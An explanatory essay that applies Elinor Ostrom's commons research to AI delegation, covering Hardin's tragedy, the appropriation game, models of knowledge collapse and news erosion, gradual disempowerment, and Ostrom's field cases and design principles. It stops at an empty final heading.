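# Ostrom's Commons Research Applied to AI Delegation

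## Shared resources, their users and the AI that acts for them

Commons research is the study of shared resources, such as pastures, fisheries, forests and groundwater, and of how their users sustain them or fail to. Its best-known figure is Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012), an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences. People and firms have recently begun to delegate writing, searching, coding and negotiating to AI systems. When each person's AI does exactly what that person wants, what happens to the things everyone depends on? Ostrom studied questions of this kind.

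People who write short stories with ideas from a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, often write better stories, but their stories resemble one another more than those written without help. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) points to several controlled studies with this pattern, in which AI raised the quality or novelty of individual work but narrowed the range across people. Each writer got the help they wanted, but the variety of stories shrank. No writer owns that variety, and readers and later writers all draw on it. The experiments measured the effect only once, in a limited setting, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno add that varied prompts, more diverse models or distrust of AI might weaken it. Ecologists and economists had debated similar cases for decades before chatbots existed.

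### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the argument its modern form in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay about population growth. He wanted people to give up the freedom to decide how many children to have, and he took his illustration from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

Hardin describes a pasture open to anyone with cattle. For a long time, war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals well below what the land can carry. Then life becomes more settled and the pasture fills up. Each herder considers whether to add one more animal. He would keep all the proceeds from its sale, a gain that Hardin puts at nearly +1, but all the herders would share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss would be only a fraction of −1. He therefore adds the animal, and then another. The other herders reason the same way, and together they ruin the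 pasture.

In symbols: if an extra animal brings its owner a gain *g* and does damage *d*, which *N* herders share equally, the owner adds it whenever *g* > *d*/*N*. The group loses by it whenever *d* > *g*. So any animal whose damage lies between *g* and *N* times *g* is a good buy for its owner and a bad one for the village. Take ten herders, a gain of 100 and damage of 300. The owner bears 30 of the damage and comes out 70 ahead. If all ten add an animal, each gains 100, bears 300 and ends up 200 poorer. (Hardin's own figures, read literally, would let the village break even, since +1 and −1 cancel. The tragedy needs a pasture already so full that another animal destroys more than it yields.)

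Hardin then applied the argument to pollution. A polluter puts something into the commons instead of taking something out, but his calculation is much the same, because his share of the harm is smaller than the cost of cleaning up his waste. Hardin thought this meant that the morality of an act depends on the state of the system at the time. A lone frontiersman who dumps his waste in a river harms nobody, but the same act in a city is unbearable, and you could not tell from a photograph whether the act was harmful. Likewise, whether a single AI-written product review does any harm depends on how many others there are.

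He had no faith in appeals to conscience, because people who ignore them take more while others hold back, and restraint declines over time. He saw two remedies. If a resource can be fenced, it can be made private property, so that whoever gains from the extra animal also bears the damage. Resources that can't be fenced, such as air and flowing water, need laws and taxes, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected." His examples included parking meters and traffic fines. Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues observed in *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) that many readers concluded only the state could bring about such an agreement.

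### Open access is not common property

The herders in Hardin's story graze their animals under open access, where there are no rules and nobody has the right or the means to limit use. Researchers who knew real common pastures and forests had instead found a known group of users with detailed rights and a long-term interest in the land. Dietz and colleagues quote Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop, who wrote in 1975 that "common property is not everyone's property."

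The correction depends on distinguishing the resource from the rules for using it. Ostrom's field calls the pasture itself a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to exclude users and that whatever one user takes leaves less for others. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 article in *Science* by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, lists four ways people can hold such a resource: open access, where nobody enforces any property right; group property, where a set of users can exclude outsiders; individual property, where a person or firm can exclude others; and government property. Hardin described a common-pool resource under open access and called it the commons. In later usage, the word means nearly the opposite, a resource together with its community and its rules.

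The confusion did practical harm. In the 1960s and 1970s many governments, especially in developing countries, took over forests, pastures and inshore fisheries because they believed a single owner would look after them. Nationalisation often produced open access instead. Dietz and colleagues write that the new law typically made the work of local stewards illegal, the state lacked the means to watch the boundaries, and users raced one another for what was left.

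The grasslands of northern Asia allow a rough comparison of property rules. According to Ostrom and colleagues, about three quarters of the pasture had degraded in the Russian part, where the state had imposed permanent collective farms. More than a third had degraded in the Chinese part, which had collectives and later individual allotments, and about a tenth in Mongolia, where herders kept their group institutions and seasonal movements. These countries differ in much besides property rules, so the figures can't isolate the cause, but they count against the idea that only private owners or the state can save a pasture.

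In *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) accepted that his most serious mistake, to judge from his critics, had been to leave out the word "unmanaged", and that he and Lloyd had analysed only commons where people feel free to help themselves. The concession was smaller than it looks, because he also wrote that a managed commons means "either socialism or the privatism of free enterprise," which leaves no place for villagers who manage a pasture themselves.

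### What Ostrom claimed

Ostrom studied those villagers. Her dissertation dealt with a groundwater basin in Southern California where heavy pumping had let salt water seep in. The users were spread over conflicting and overlapping jurisdictions but still managed to settle. She went on to compare irrigation systems, fisheries and mountain villages in many countries. She claimed that communities sometimes, but not always, govern shared resources themselves, and keep doing so for generations, under conditions that a researcher can study. Ostrom and colleagues call tragedies of the commons "real, but not inevitable." Her eight well-known design principles are features she found in the institutions that lasted.

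The dispute with Hardin rests on a disagreement about how people behave. In a later encyclopedia entry, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin maintained that one imperfect person is enough to spoil an unmanaged commons for everyone. In his account, that person gets ahead, the others see that they are losing out, and some of them drop their own restraint. Ostrom and colleagues think the outcome depends on the mix of users. Some never cooperate. Others cooperate once they are sure that nobody will exploit them, or go first in the hope that others will follow, and there may be a few real altruists. Cooperation can then survive some free-riders, people who enjoy the benefit and leave the cost to others, if there are not too many of them at the start and the rest can learn whom to trust. Ostrom and colleagues report that field research and laboratory experiments contradict the purely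 selfish model when people can talk, punish one another or make new rules, none of which Hardin's herders can do.

Users are more likely to organise when the resource is neither ruined nor so plentiful that limits seem pointless, and when they have reliable signs of its state. It also helps if they depend on it for much of their living, have some freedom to make their own rules and already trust each other a little. Size, complexity and clashing interests all make agreement harder. In most of the successes that Ostrom and colleagues drew on, the group was within a single country. For global problems Ostrom favoured polycentric governance, in which several independent decision centres take account of one another, and the evidence for that has to be considered separately. A resource that people all over the world use through AI, and that may change a good deal within a year or two, starts with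 few of the conditions that help users organise.

### Three roles for a delegate

AI delegation means letting an AI system act, decide or produce work for a person or organisation that sets its goal. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term more narrowly, for cases in which someone relies on an AI's advice for a consequential decision with little checking or thought of their own. This definition suits their interest in human judgment, though they concede that nobody yet knows how common such delegation is, since most studies record intentions or self-reported use. The broader definition works better for shared resources, because an agent that fetches two hundred web pages puts the same load on the servers whether or not its user checks the answer carefully.

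An AI delegate can multiply how much its user takes from a shared resource. A job seeker who used to write five applications a week can send two hundred, and every applicant is competing for the same recruiters' attention. Each extra application is like the extra animal that Hardin's herder adds to a shared pasture. Hardin's calculation left out the money and work needed to buy and tend a cow, which would slow the growth of a real herd. Sending one more AI-written application takes almost no money or effort, so Hardin's model fits the job seeker better than it fits most real herders.

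An AI delegate can also replace contributions its user used to make to a shared resource. Someone who once posted a question on a public forum, where thousands of later visitors could read the answer, now asks a chatbot in private. The forum gets less provision, even though nobody has taken anything from it. Provision is commons researchers' term for the work or money that creates, maintains or renews a shared resource. The pasture story explains little of this, because grass grows without anyone's help, but Ostrom and colleagues count failure to contribute to upkeep as a form of free-riding, alongside overuse.

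A herder who walks the pasture sees the bare patches and meets the neighbours, but a person whose AI agent buys, books and bargains for them may see only the result. Ostrom and colleagues argue that people who can identify one another are more likely than strangers to develop norms that limit use. When an agent behaves badly, it is unclear whose reputation suffers or whether its user ever hears the complaint. Delegation could also help, since a program might keep to a rule that a tired or greedy person would break. In either case, the user is still an appropriator, the commons researchers' term for anyone who takes units from a shared resource, in person or through an agent.

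For example, someone might ask an AI agent to find a plumber. The agent reads three hundred reviews, but the user never writes one. The agent also negotiates the price with the plumber's agent, without either person taking part.

### Losing influence without a faulty machine

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents the most far-reaching version of the worry. It argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no one deliberately misuses AI and no misaligned system, one that pursues goals its makers and users do not want, suddenly seizes power. Discussions of catastrophic AI risk usually focus on those two scenarios.

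They argue that those institutions serve people fairly well at present because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the institutions cannot run without people. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive. If AI does most of the work, the revenue comes from AI profits and that reason weakens, much as it does in states that depend on oil. The economy and culture become less dependent on people in a similar way, and a loss in one area speeds up losses in the others, since money buys political influence and politics shapes the economy. Local incentives are enough to drive the process, because a firm that insists on close human oversight falls behind a rival that doesn't. They write that this drift can occur "even while each individual AI system successfully follows the local specification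 ..."

Later work applies the idea more directly to everyday delegation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as the gradual build-up of local delegations, many of them rational for whoever made them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that human workers will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are efficient, but their output departs from the values that people working without AI would have expressed, people can lose influence even while they still take part in the work.

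These claims are argued rather than measured, and commons research can't settle most of them. Studies of fisheries don't show whether AI will take over nearly all human work, or how a state that lived on AI profits would treat its citizens. But Kulveit and colleagues also consider the obvious objection that people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. "Not necessarily," they answer, because firms that profit from replacing people will use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Commons research can help test this part of the argument, namely whether people who each gain by delegating can see a shared loss while it is still small enough to repair, and then hold one another to a limit.

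Ostrom's cases are a reason not to treat failure as inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues add a difficulty that Hardin's herders never faced. The herders can still meet to agree on a limit when the grass fails, but gradual disempowerment also weakens the state and the culture through which people would agree on one.

### Information, trust and expertise

One shared resource is the information ecosystem, made up of the web's pages, forums, encyclopedias, news and reviews, and the people who write and correct them. In 1999, Ostrom and colleagues listed the World Wide Web as a common-pool resource, alongside irrigation systems. The label needs care, because economists distinguish goods that use depletes from goods that it doesn't, and reading a page does not use it up. But the ecosystem can be damaged in other ways. Automated readers can overload servers, and contributors can leave once nobody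 visits. Easily produced machine-written text can also flood the web, which is the same problem as Hardin's pollution case.

Generalized trust, the expectation that most strangers will behave honestly, is a less obvious shared resource than a pasture. A buyer relies on it when she pays a seller she will never meet, as does an employer reading a cover letter. Suppose a thousand people each have an AI write a letter full of personal warmth. Each benefits from the reader's belief that such letters mean something, but together they may give the reader reason to stop believing it. The user's absence matters a great deal here, because the warmth was supposed to be evidence that somebody had taken the trouble to write.

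Human expertise is the stock of people who can do skilled work and can tell when a machine has done it badly. It lasts only if someone trains beginners, but trained beginners can leave for a competitor, so every employer has some reason to let others pay for the training. AI strengthens that reason even before it can do the job. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals put less into skills they expect AI to take over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the switch to AI more likely and more necessary. A firm can contribute to this without dismissing anyone, by leaving a trainee's post empty for another year.

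## What kind of good is being eroded, and what the models predict

A crawler, a program that fetches web pages in bulk, and a firm that leaves a trainee's post empty can both wear down something that people share. A limit on use would help with the crawler, which takes up capacity on somebody's servers every time it runs, but not with the empty post, which takes nothing from anyone. Economists tell such cases apart by asking how hard it is to keep people from using a good (excludability) and how far one person's use reduces what is left for others (subtractability). Cole and McGinnis, in a volume of papers by Elinor Ostrom and her husband Vincent, trace these questions to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used them in 1954 to separate private from public goods. The Ostroms introduced the term common-pool resource in 1977.

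Goods fall into four kinds, depending on whether people can be kept from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. Acheson (2011) lists these as public goods, common-pool resources, toll goods and private goods. A sandwich is a private good, since the shop can refuse to sell it and eating it leaves none for anyone else. A film on a subscription service is a toll good, because the company can shut out people who don't pay, but watching the film doesn't use it up. Fish in the open sea are a common-pool resource, because keeping boats away is costly and each catch leaves fewer fish. A weather forecast on the radio is a public good, since anyone can listen and no listener uses it up. The usual problem with public goods is free-riding, which Dietz and colleagues connect with Mancur Olson's work of 1965.

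A good can move from one kind to another. Paniagua (2020), in *The Ostroms and the contestable nature of goods*, points out that the Ostroms treated excludability and subtractability as matters of degree that depend on the technology and institutions of the time. A login page can quickly turn a public web page into a toll good by making it excludable. Cheap crawlers have made small websites more subtractable. When only people read a small website, one more reader made no difference to the rest, but ten thousand automated requests a minute can shut everyone else out.

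### Overuse, neglect and pollution

Information, trust and expertise each contain several goods, and AI delegation harms them in different ways.

| What people share | Can anyone keep users out? | Does use leave less for others? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the open web | Only by closing it off | No | Too little new text; worthless text mixed in |
| Server capacity | Yes, at some cost | Yes, at busy times | Overuse |
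| Readers' attention | Poorly | Yes | Overuse |
| Reviewers' time | Partly, with caps or fees | Yes | Overuse |
| Contributors' motive | Nobody takes it | No, but it fades without visits and thanks | Neglect |
| Trust between strangers | Hardly | Unclear | Pollution by deception |
| The pool of experts | Employers can't keep rivals from hiring those they train | Yes, for an expert's hours | Too little training |

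Reviewers' time is the closest thing here to Hardin's pasture. A journal's pool of referees doesn't grow with the number of manuscripts it receives, so each new submission lengthens the wait for all the others. Reading a forum post doesn't use it up, but the forum needs people to keep writing new ones, and they may do so because readers came and thanked them for earlier posts. Experts are harder to classify. A surgeon's time is a private good, but her training suffers from free-riding much as a public good does. Whether trust wears out with use is a separate question, though deception plainly damages it, as pollution damages a commons.

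Overuse calls for a limit on how much people take. A website can cap requests per minute, and a journal can charge for submissions. A limit won't help an encyclopedia that lacks writers, because turning readers away doesn't produce articles. Somebody has to pay or oblige people to write them, or thank those who do. With pollution, the people who dump worthless text have to bear some of the burden it creates, or someone has to filter it out.

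It's easy to pick a remedy that fixes overuse but makes neglect worse. If a forum hides its pages behind a login to protect its servers from crawlers, it also loses the passing readers whose visits and thanks kept people answering questions.

### Data, chips and models are a separate question

Some recent work on AI and the commons concerns a different set of resources, the ones developers need to build AI. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sorts them into five layers: data, computing power, trained models, energy, and a layer for knowledge and evaluation that holds benchmarks, documentation and open software. He crosses these layers with Ostrom's eight design principles, such as clear boundaries and monitors who answer to the users, to make a grid of forty cells. He then places institutions on the grid by what they pool and how they govern it. A data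 cooperative, whose members jointly own a collection of data, belongs mainly in the data row. A public computing programme belongs in the compute row, where he rates it strong on monitoring and weak on letting users change the rules.

Garrido-Merchán grants that copying a dataset doesn't diminish it. He bases his case on upkeep, since curating, documenting and hosting data take labour and equipment, which are subtractable. This test is loose, because almost anything needs upkeep. Computing power, which he describes as easy to meter and withhold, is an ordinary private good by the two questions above. He includes it because a community can choose to hold it jointly. He uses "commons" to mean a way of making decisions about a resource, whatever kind of good it is.

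His taxonomy helps with the question of who controls AI, but much less with what AI use erodes. Members of a cooperative could own the data, the chips and the model, vote on every rule, and still each use the model to send two hundred job applications a week. The two questions overlap in training data, because developers train models on text from the web, and a web with less new writing is a poorer source for the next model.

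### The appropriation game

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) uses an exact model of overuse, called the appropriation game. The paper challenged the common assumption that people who face a strong temptation can't keep to a limit unless an outsider enforces it. In the game, each user divides effort between a shared resource and another activity. Effort elsewhere earns a safe 5 per unit. Effort on the resource earns the group 23*X* − 0.25*X*², where *X* is the group's total effort on the resource, and each user receives a share in proportion to their effort on it.

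The first unit of effort brings in almost 23, and each further unit brings in less. After subtracting the 5 per unit that the effort could have earned elsewhere, the group's surplus from *X* units is 18*X* − 0.25*X*². One more unit adds 18 − 0.5*X* to the surplus. This reaches zero at *X* = 36, where the surplus is at its maximum of 324.

A user who decides alone considers only his own surplus. If he puts in *x* units of effort and total effort is *X*, his surplus is *x*(18 − 0.25*X*), and one more unit brings him 18 − 0.25*X* − 0.25*x*. The last term is his loss from the lower return on the effort he has already put in. The extra unit also lowers the return on everyone else's effort, but they bear that loss. With eight identical users, nobody gains from a further unit once each has put in 8. Total effort is then 64 and total surplus is 128, which is nearly twice the effort that would maximize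 their joint surplus and about two fifths of that maximum surplus.

In general, *n* independent users keep 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² of the maximum. A sole owner keeps all of it, two users keep 89 per cent, eight keep 39.5 per cent, and a hundred keep about 4 per cent.

Now suppose that AI does the work, cutting the user's cost per unit of effort from 5 to 1. The best total effort rises to 44 and the largest possible surplus to 484. The eight users together put in about 78 units and keep a surplus of about 191. That is still 39.5 per cent of the largest possible surplus, because the percentage depends only on the number of users, but the loss grows from 196 to about 293.

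The eight users would probably tell a researcher that AI had helped them, and they would be right, since their net return rises from 128 to 191. But the resource's gross return falls from 448 to about 269, and the users come out ahead only because they put so little into getting it.

Making a resource easier to use also attracts newcomers, who can undo the gain. Once use is easier, fourteen users would share a surplus of about 120, less than the original eight shared when it was harder. A hundred users would share 19. Judging by these numbers, the arrival of people who previously couldn't crawl the web or apply for two hundred jobs may matter more than extra activity by those who always could.

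### What the game leaves out

In the game, all users are alike and know the return curve. Like Hardin's herders, they can't talk, punish anyone or change the rules. In *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom reports that people do overharvest in the laboratory when they are isolated and anonymous.

The most serious omission is regeneration. The return curve stays the same however heavily people use the resource, but fish and grass grow back at a rate that depends on how much is left. If a stock of 1,000 tonnes of fish grows by a tenth each year, a village can catch 100 tonnes a year indefinitely. It could instead catch 150 tonnes a year for eleven years, but in the twelfth there would be fewer than 150 tonnes left. Anyone who judged the fishery one year at a time would prefer the larger catch until then.

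The game also leaves out people who contribute, and for knowledge, neglect is at least as much of a worry as overuse. Knowledge isn't depleted by use, but it loses value as the world changes and stays useful only if somebody keeps learning and reporting. Two recent economic models are built on this premise.

### Learning as a by-product

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about the patient and also about the disease. What she learns about the disease can help every other doctor, but she earns nothing extra for it. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds its model on this by-product. In the model, effort produces both general knowledge, which is useful to everybody, and context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. In the basic version, AI gives advice only about the individual situation.

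They assume that context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge, as a list of symptoms is to someone who doesn't understand the disease. They also assume that each person's contribution to the general stock is too small for them to care about, so people study only to help with their own case. A larger stock of general knowledge then makes study more worthwhile, and better AI advice makes it less so.

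The stock, *X*, measures how precisely the community knows something that keeps drifting at random. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a higher *X* means a sharper picture.) From one period to the next it follows this rule:

1/*X*(next) = 1/(*X* + *λIe*) + *Σ*²

Here *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who pool what they learn, *λ* is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields, and *Σ*² is the speed at which the world changes. General knowledge becomes more precise with effort and less precise as the world changes. The accuracy of AI advice doesn't appear in the rule because it affects general knowledge only through *e*.

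In the model, whether a community with very little general knowledge can rebuild it depends on how sharply people cut back on study when the reward for it falls. Economists express this response as an elasticity, and the critical value is 4. At that value, a 10 per cent fall in the reward reduces study by about a third.

The number comes from the case where *X* is small. If the stock halves, the effort needed to keep it from shrinking further drops to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the effort people actually make drops only to a half, which is more than enough, so the stock recovers. With an elasticity of 6, it drops to an eighth, and the stock keeps shrinking.

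If the elasticity is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up with a positive stock, though better AI makes that stock smaller. If the elasticity is above 4, a community whose stock falls below a certain threshold eventually loses all of it, and better AI raises the threshold until no starting stock is high enough. In this end state, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse, the AI's advice is as accurate as ever, but nobody knows enough to use it.

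Under a mild technical condition, welfare falls once AI accuracy passes a certain level, whether the elasticity of effort is above or below the critical value. Low elasticity rules out the trap, but general knowledge and welfare still shrink slowly towards zero as accuracy grows without limit.

An elasticity of 4 seems high for a medical student with exams to pass, but it is easier to imagine for a programmer who can either work out why a fix works or simply accept it. The people in the model live for only one period, so nobody studies now to be better at the job in ten years. Real professionals do, which should make their effort steadier. On the other hand, the critical elasticity is lower if the public by-product shrinks faster than the effort itself, as it might where only deep study turns up anything new. If the by-product is proportional to the square of effort, an elasticity of 2 is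 enough for the trap.

Pooling what people learn more widely always helps in the basic model, but with steeply diminishing returns. For very large pools, a community can tolerate twice the AI accuracy only if it roughly squares the size of the pool, for instance from a thousand people to a million. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a regulator who switches off the AI's advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently caps its accuracy.

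### Visits that pay for the news

Newspapers produce general knowledge on purpose, and for a long time advertisers paid for it because it attracted readers. In *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025) model what happens when those readers stop coming. A stock of true information loses value at a constant rate as the world changes, and producers replenish it with new reporting. How much they produce depends on (1 − *λ*)*v*/*c*, where *λ* is the share of their searching and reading time that people spend with an AI system or a platform instead of visiting the producers, *v* is the value readers put on new information, and *c* is the cost of producing it.

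A rise in *λ* always shrinks the stock. AI also makes information easier to find and process, which could either grow or shrink the stock, because reporting gets cheaper but a scoop is worth less when everyone has it a minute later. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare the stock to a pie. AI immediately gives each person a larger share, but the pie may then slowly shrink until each person has less than before.

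The stock of information can collapse abruptly once *λ* passes a threshold. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's diagrams use a curve that is illustrative, not estimated from data. On that curve, the long-run stock falls by about a fifth when *λ* rises from 0.2 to 0.4. Just past 0.5, no positive stock can sustain itself, so it runs down to zero. This happens because they assume that new information becomes too expensive to produce, relative to its value, when the stock is nearly gone, since reporters need background knowledge to find anything out.

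In the model, some reports are lies because a lie costs less to produce than a true report and some readers can't spot it. If all readers value new information equally, nobody lies when the share of readers who can spot a lie, plus the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of a true report, is above 1. If 70 per cent of readers can spot a lie and a lie costs half as much as a true report, the total is 1.2 and all reporting is honest. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to a quarter of the cost of a true report, the total falls to 0.95 and, with the setting used in the diagrams, about 40 per cent of new information is false. If the cost falls to a tenth, 93 per cent is false.

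This is hard to believe as a forecast, since producers in the model have no reputation to lose. The direction of the predicted effect is more credible than its size. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also note that fact-checking is itself a public good, so people will do too little of it unless a government steps in.

The result for honest news depends on the assumption that newspapers earn all their income from visits. The model has no subscriptions, and AI companies pay nothing for what they use. If they did pay, lost visits would matter less. A monopoly AI company would have some reason to leave newspapers enough readers to survive, because it would need their reporting the next year. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that competing companies might not hold back, though they leave that question to future research. If they didn't, AI companies would deplete the reporting they all depend on, as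 the herders in Hardin's example deplete their shared pasture.

### Doubts about knowledge erosion

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, accept that AI could erode shared knowledge but see no proof that collapse is coming. Their most important objection to Acemoglu and colleagues is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, has added to what all biologists know.

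Kallel and El Louadi write that the model assumes AI contributes nothing to general knowledge, but this is true only of the basic version. In one extension, Acemoglu and colleagues give AI a steady output of general knowledge. The stock of knowledge then never reaches zero, though better personal advice still lowers it. In another, better AI also improves the pooling of what people learn, but the stock still erodes unless pooling improves fast enough. Neither extension covers the case in which the same progress improves AI's advice and speeds up its discoveries. Kallel and El Louadi add a term for this to a simplified version of the model and conclude that the stock could then rise. No one in this exchange has estimated the size of this effect. It would help less with news, because someone still has to find out what happened at events such as council meetings.

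Kallel and El Louadi also object that the trap depends on an elasticity which Acemoglu and colleagues never measured. They are right, so nobody can yet say which professions, if any, are at risk. However, they define the elasticity as the fall in effort when AI becomes more accurate, while the critical value of 4 applies to the fall in effort when the reward for effort shrinks. A study could therefore measure their elasticity without showing whether a profession is above or below 4. They propose comparing teams that receive AI assistants at different times, but concede that this would capture visible public contributions and not the underlying behaviour.

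They also say the model's most distinctive prediction is that AI advice will itself get worse in fields that have passed the threshold, but this prediction comes from their own simplified version. In the original model by Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of the advice is fixed, so a chatbot that stayed excellent for decades would not refute it.

A better test is what people do with the time they save. If they move on to harder problems and share what they find, the public by-product could grow. Kallel and El Louadi say the central mechanism would fail in that case. The decline of public question-and-answer sites doesn't show that people are reasoning less, since they may be reasoning just as much in private chats.

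Kallel and El Louadi add two arguments from outside the model. People have raised similar alarms since Socrates warned that writing would make learners forgetful, and most were wrong. That is a reason for some caution, but they point out that writing stored the results of reasoning, while people can ask AI to do the reasoning. They also argue that no company will make its product worse on purpose, and that states which lead in AI will resist a cap on accuracy. This counts against the regulator's remedy but not against the mechanism. They would rather strengthen open repositories, universities and professional bodies, which a single country or profession can do without a treaty.

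Both sides of this argument expect the erosion to affect doctors less than most other professionals. Kallel and El Louadi cite liability, licensing and reputation, while Acemoglu and colleagues cite the minimum years of medical training, which keep some learning going however good the AI's advice becomes.

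## Field studies of lasting commons and the eight design principles

Unlike the participants in the appropriation game and the models of knowledge collapse, real users of pastures and canals can call meetings. Some groups of them have been meeting for more than five hundred years.

By the 1980s researchers had written a lot about such groups, but most cited only work from their own discipline or region. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, brought their findings together. A colleague at Indiana University quickly found nearly 1,000 case studies, and the count later approached 5,000. Ostrom's team kept those that came from long fieldwork and described the resource, its users, their rules and the results. They then answered the same questions about each case, using a coding form based on the IAD framework, Ostrom's scheme for describing who may do what and under which rules.

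Ostrom chose cases for the book that showed the process clearly, much as a biologist picks a simple organism to study. She never claimed that they were a random sample. Some groups, in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines, had maintained a resource and the rules for using it for over a century. She compared them with Californian groundwater users who had recently built new institutions, and with fragile or failed cases such as the fisheries at Bodrum in Turkey and Mawelle in Sri Lanka. She counted a case as a failure if users had wasted most of the possible gain, fought violently or depleted the resource.

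Ostrom's cases were all small, each involving between 50 and 15,000 people within one country who depended heavily on a scarce, renewable resource. She left out one-sided pollution, in which some people do the damage and others suffer it. That omission matters for machine-written text because someone who floods a forum with such text may never read the forum.

### Cows, water and fishing spots

Törbel is a village of about 600 people on a steep slope in the Swiss canton of Valais. The villagers own their gardens, grainfields and most of their meadows privately. They hold the high summer pasture (the alp), the forests and the paths in common. In 1483 the villagers signed articles setting up an association to regulate the common land. A stranger who bought a field in Törbel got no grazing rights with it, and the existing rights-holders decided whether to admit him.

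In 1517 the villagers wrote down a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the alp than he could feed over the winter. This stopped anyone from buying a herd in spring to fatten on common grass. A local official fined those who exceeded their quota and kept half the fine. Cheating was hard to hide, because the villagers had to count each family's cows anyway to share out the summer's cheese. Owners also contributed work or fees, usually in proportion to their cattle, to maintain the paths, manure the pasture and repair avalanche damage. The anthropologist Robert Netting, whose fieldwork Ostrom used, found that the land had stayed productive for centuries. Late marriage, celibacy and emigration also helped by keeping the population down until the nineteenth century.

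Near Valencia, in eastern Spain, farmers draw water from the Turia River through canals that serve 16,000 hectares, mostly in plots of less than one hectare. Stealing water in a dry spell could save a season's crop. In 1435, 84 farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery to settle who had a right to water, how to share it in good and bad years, who would maintain the canals and what rule-breakers would pay.

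When water is low, as it usually is, the farmers take turns from the head of a channel to its tail. When the water reaches a farmer, he opens his gate and takes as much as his crops need, provided he wastes none. If he isn't ready, he waits for the next round, so he stays close to the canal as his turn approaches and can easily watch the farmers ahead of him. In a severe drought, the crops in most need get water first. The farmers on each canal elect a chief officer, the syndic, who must farm there himself and who hires guards to patrol the canal. On Thursday mornings the syndics of seven canals sit as a water court outside the cathedral. They hear disputes in public, without lawyers, and decide on the spot. The syndic of the canal in dispute takes no part in the decision.

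Surviving books of fines from Castellón, which had a similar system, list 441 fines for 1443 and 499 for 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had some 25 chances a year to take water illegally, and the books list about 200 such thefts a year, a rate of 0.8 per cent. Even if the guards missed three thefts out of four, the farmers obeyed the rules about 97 per cent of the time. The usual fine was a few pennies at most. Ostrom thinks heavier fines would have embittered farmers who normally obeyed but had once been desperate.

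In the early 1970s, the 100 or so fishers of Alanya, on the Turkish coast, were quarrelling over the best spots, sometimes violently. Half of them belonged to the local cooperative, which spent more than a decade working out a solution. Each September the fishers list the usable sites, spaced so that a net at one doesn't block the fish from the next, and draw lots for them. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day from January to May. Because the fish migrate along the coast, the change of direction gives everyone an equal chance to catch them.

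An Alanya fisher who has a good site for the day is sure to get there early, so anyone trying to take it would find him already there. The other fishers back him because they will want the same support when they have the good sites. They have settled the few violations in the coffeehouse. Ostrom points out that government officials could not have mapped the sites without fishing there for a long time. Alanya's rules were little more than a decade old, so they are evidence that users can invent good rules, but they don't show whether such rules last for generations.

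### Eight features of lasting institutions

The villagers of Törbel count the cows sent to summer pasture, the farmers of Valencia take turns irrigating, and the fishers of Alanya rotate among fishing spots. Ostrom found no single rule common to all her lasting cases, so she looked for more general features that the rules shared and arrived at eight design principles.

1. Clear boundaries. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. Without this, whatever members leave alone is there for strangers to take. Törbel's bar on outsiders and Alanya's list of licensed fishers both meet the need.
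2. Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions. Valencia's farmers change their rules in a drought because a rule made for a wet year would ruin some of them. Törbel's owners work in proportion to their cattle, which keeps people from feeling that they are maintaining a neighbour's pasture.
3. A say in the rules. Most of the people whom a rule affects can help to change it. Conditions shift, and the users are often the first to notice, as in Alanya's years of trial and error.
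4. Accountable monitoring. Monitors check both the resource and its users, and they either are users themselves or answer to them. People are readier to hold back when they can see that others are doing so. A syndic in Valencia who shares water unfairly can lose his post.
5. Graduated sanctions. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence and the offender's record. In the Japanese mountain villages that Ostrom studied, a guard might let an occasional offender off for some sake, but the village could banish the worst. This keeps a decent person who has slipped once inside the group.
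6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes. Even honest people will disagree about whether a neighbour has wasted water. Valencia has its court and Alanya its coffeehouse.
7. The right to organise. Outside authorities don't challenge the users' right to make their own rules. If they did, anyone who disliked a rule could appeal over the group's head. Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over "local arrangements", and Alanya's fishers left a signed copy of their list with the mayor each year.
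8. Nested levels. Where a resource is part of a larger system, small groups work inside bigger ones. Valencia's syndics meet as a second body to decide when low-water rules begin on all seven canals. In the few Swiss cases of overgrazing, one cause was that several villages shared an alp without common rules.

### Tests across many cases

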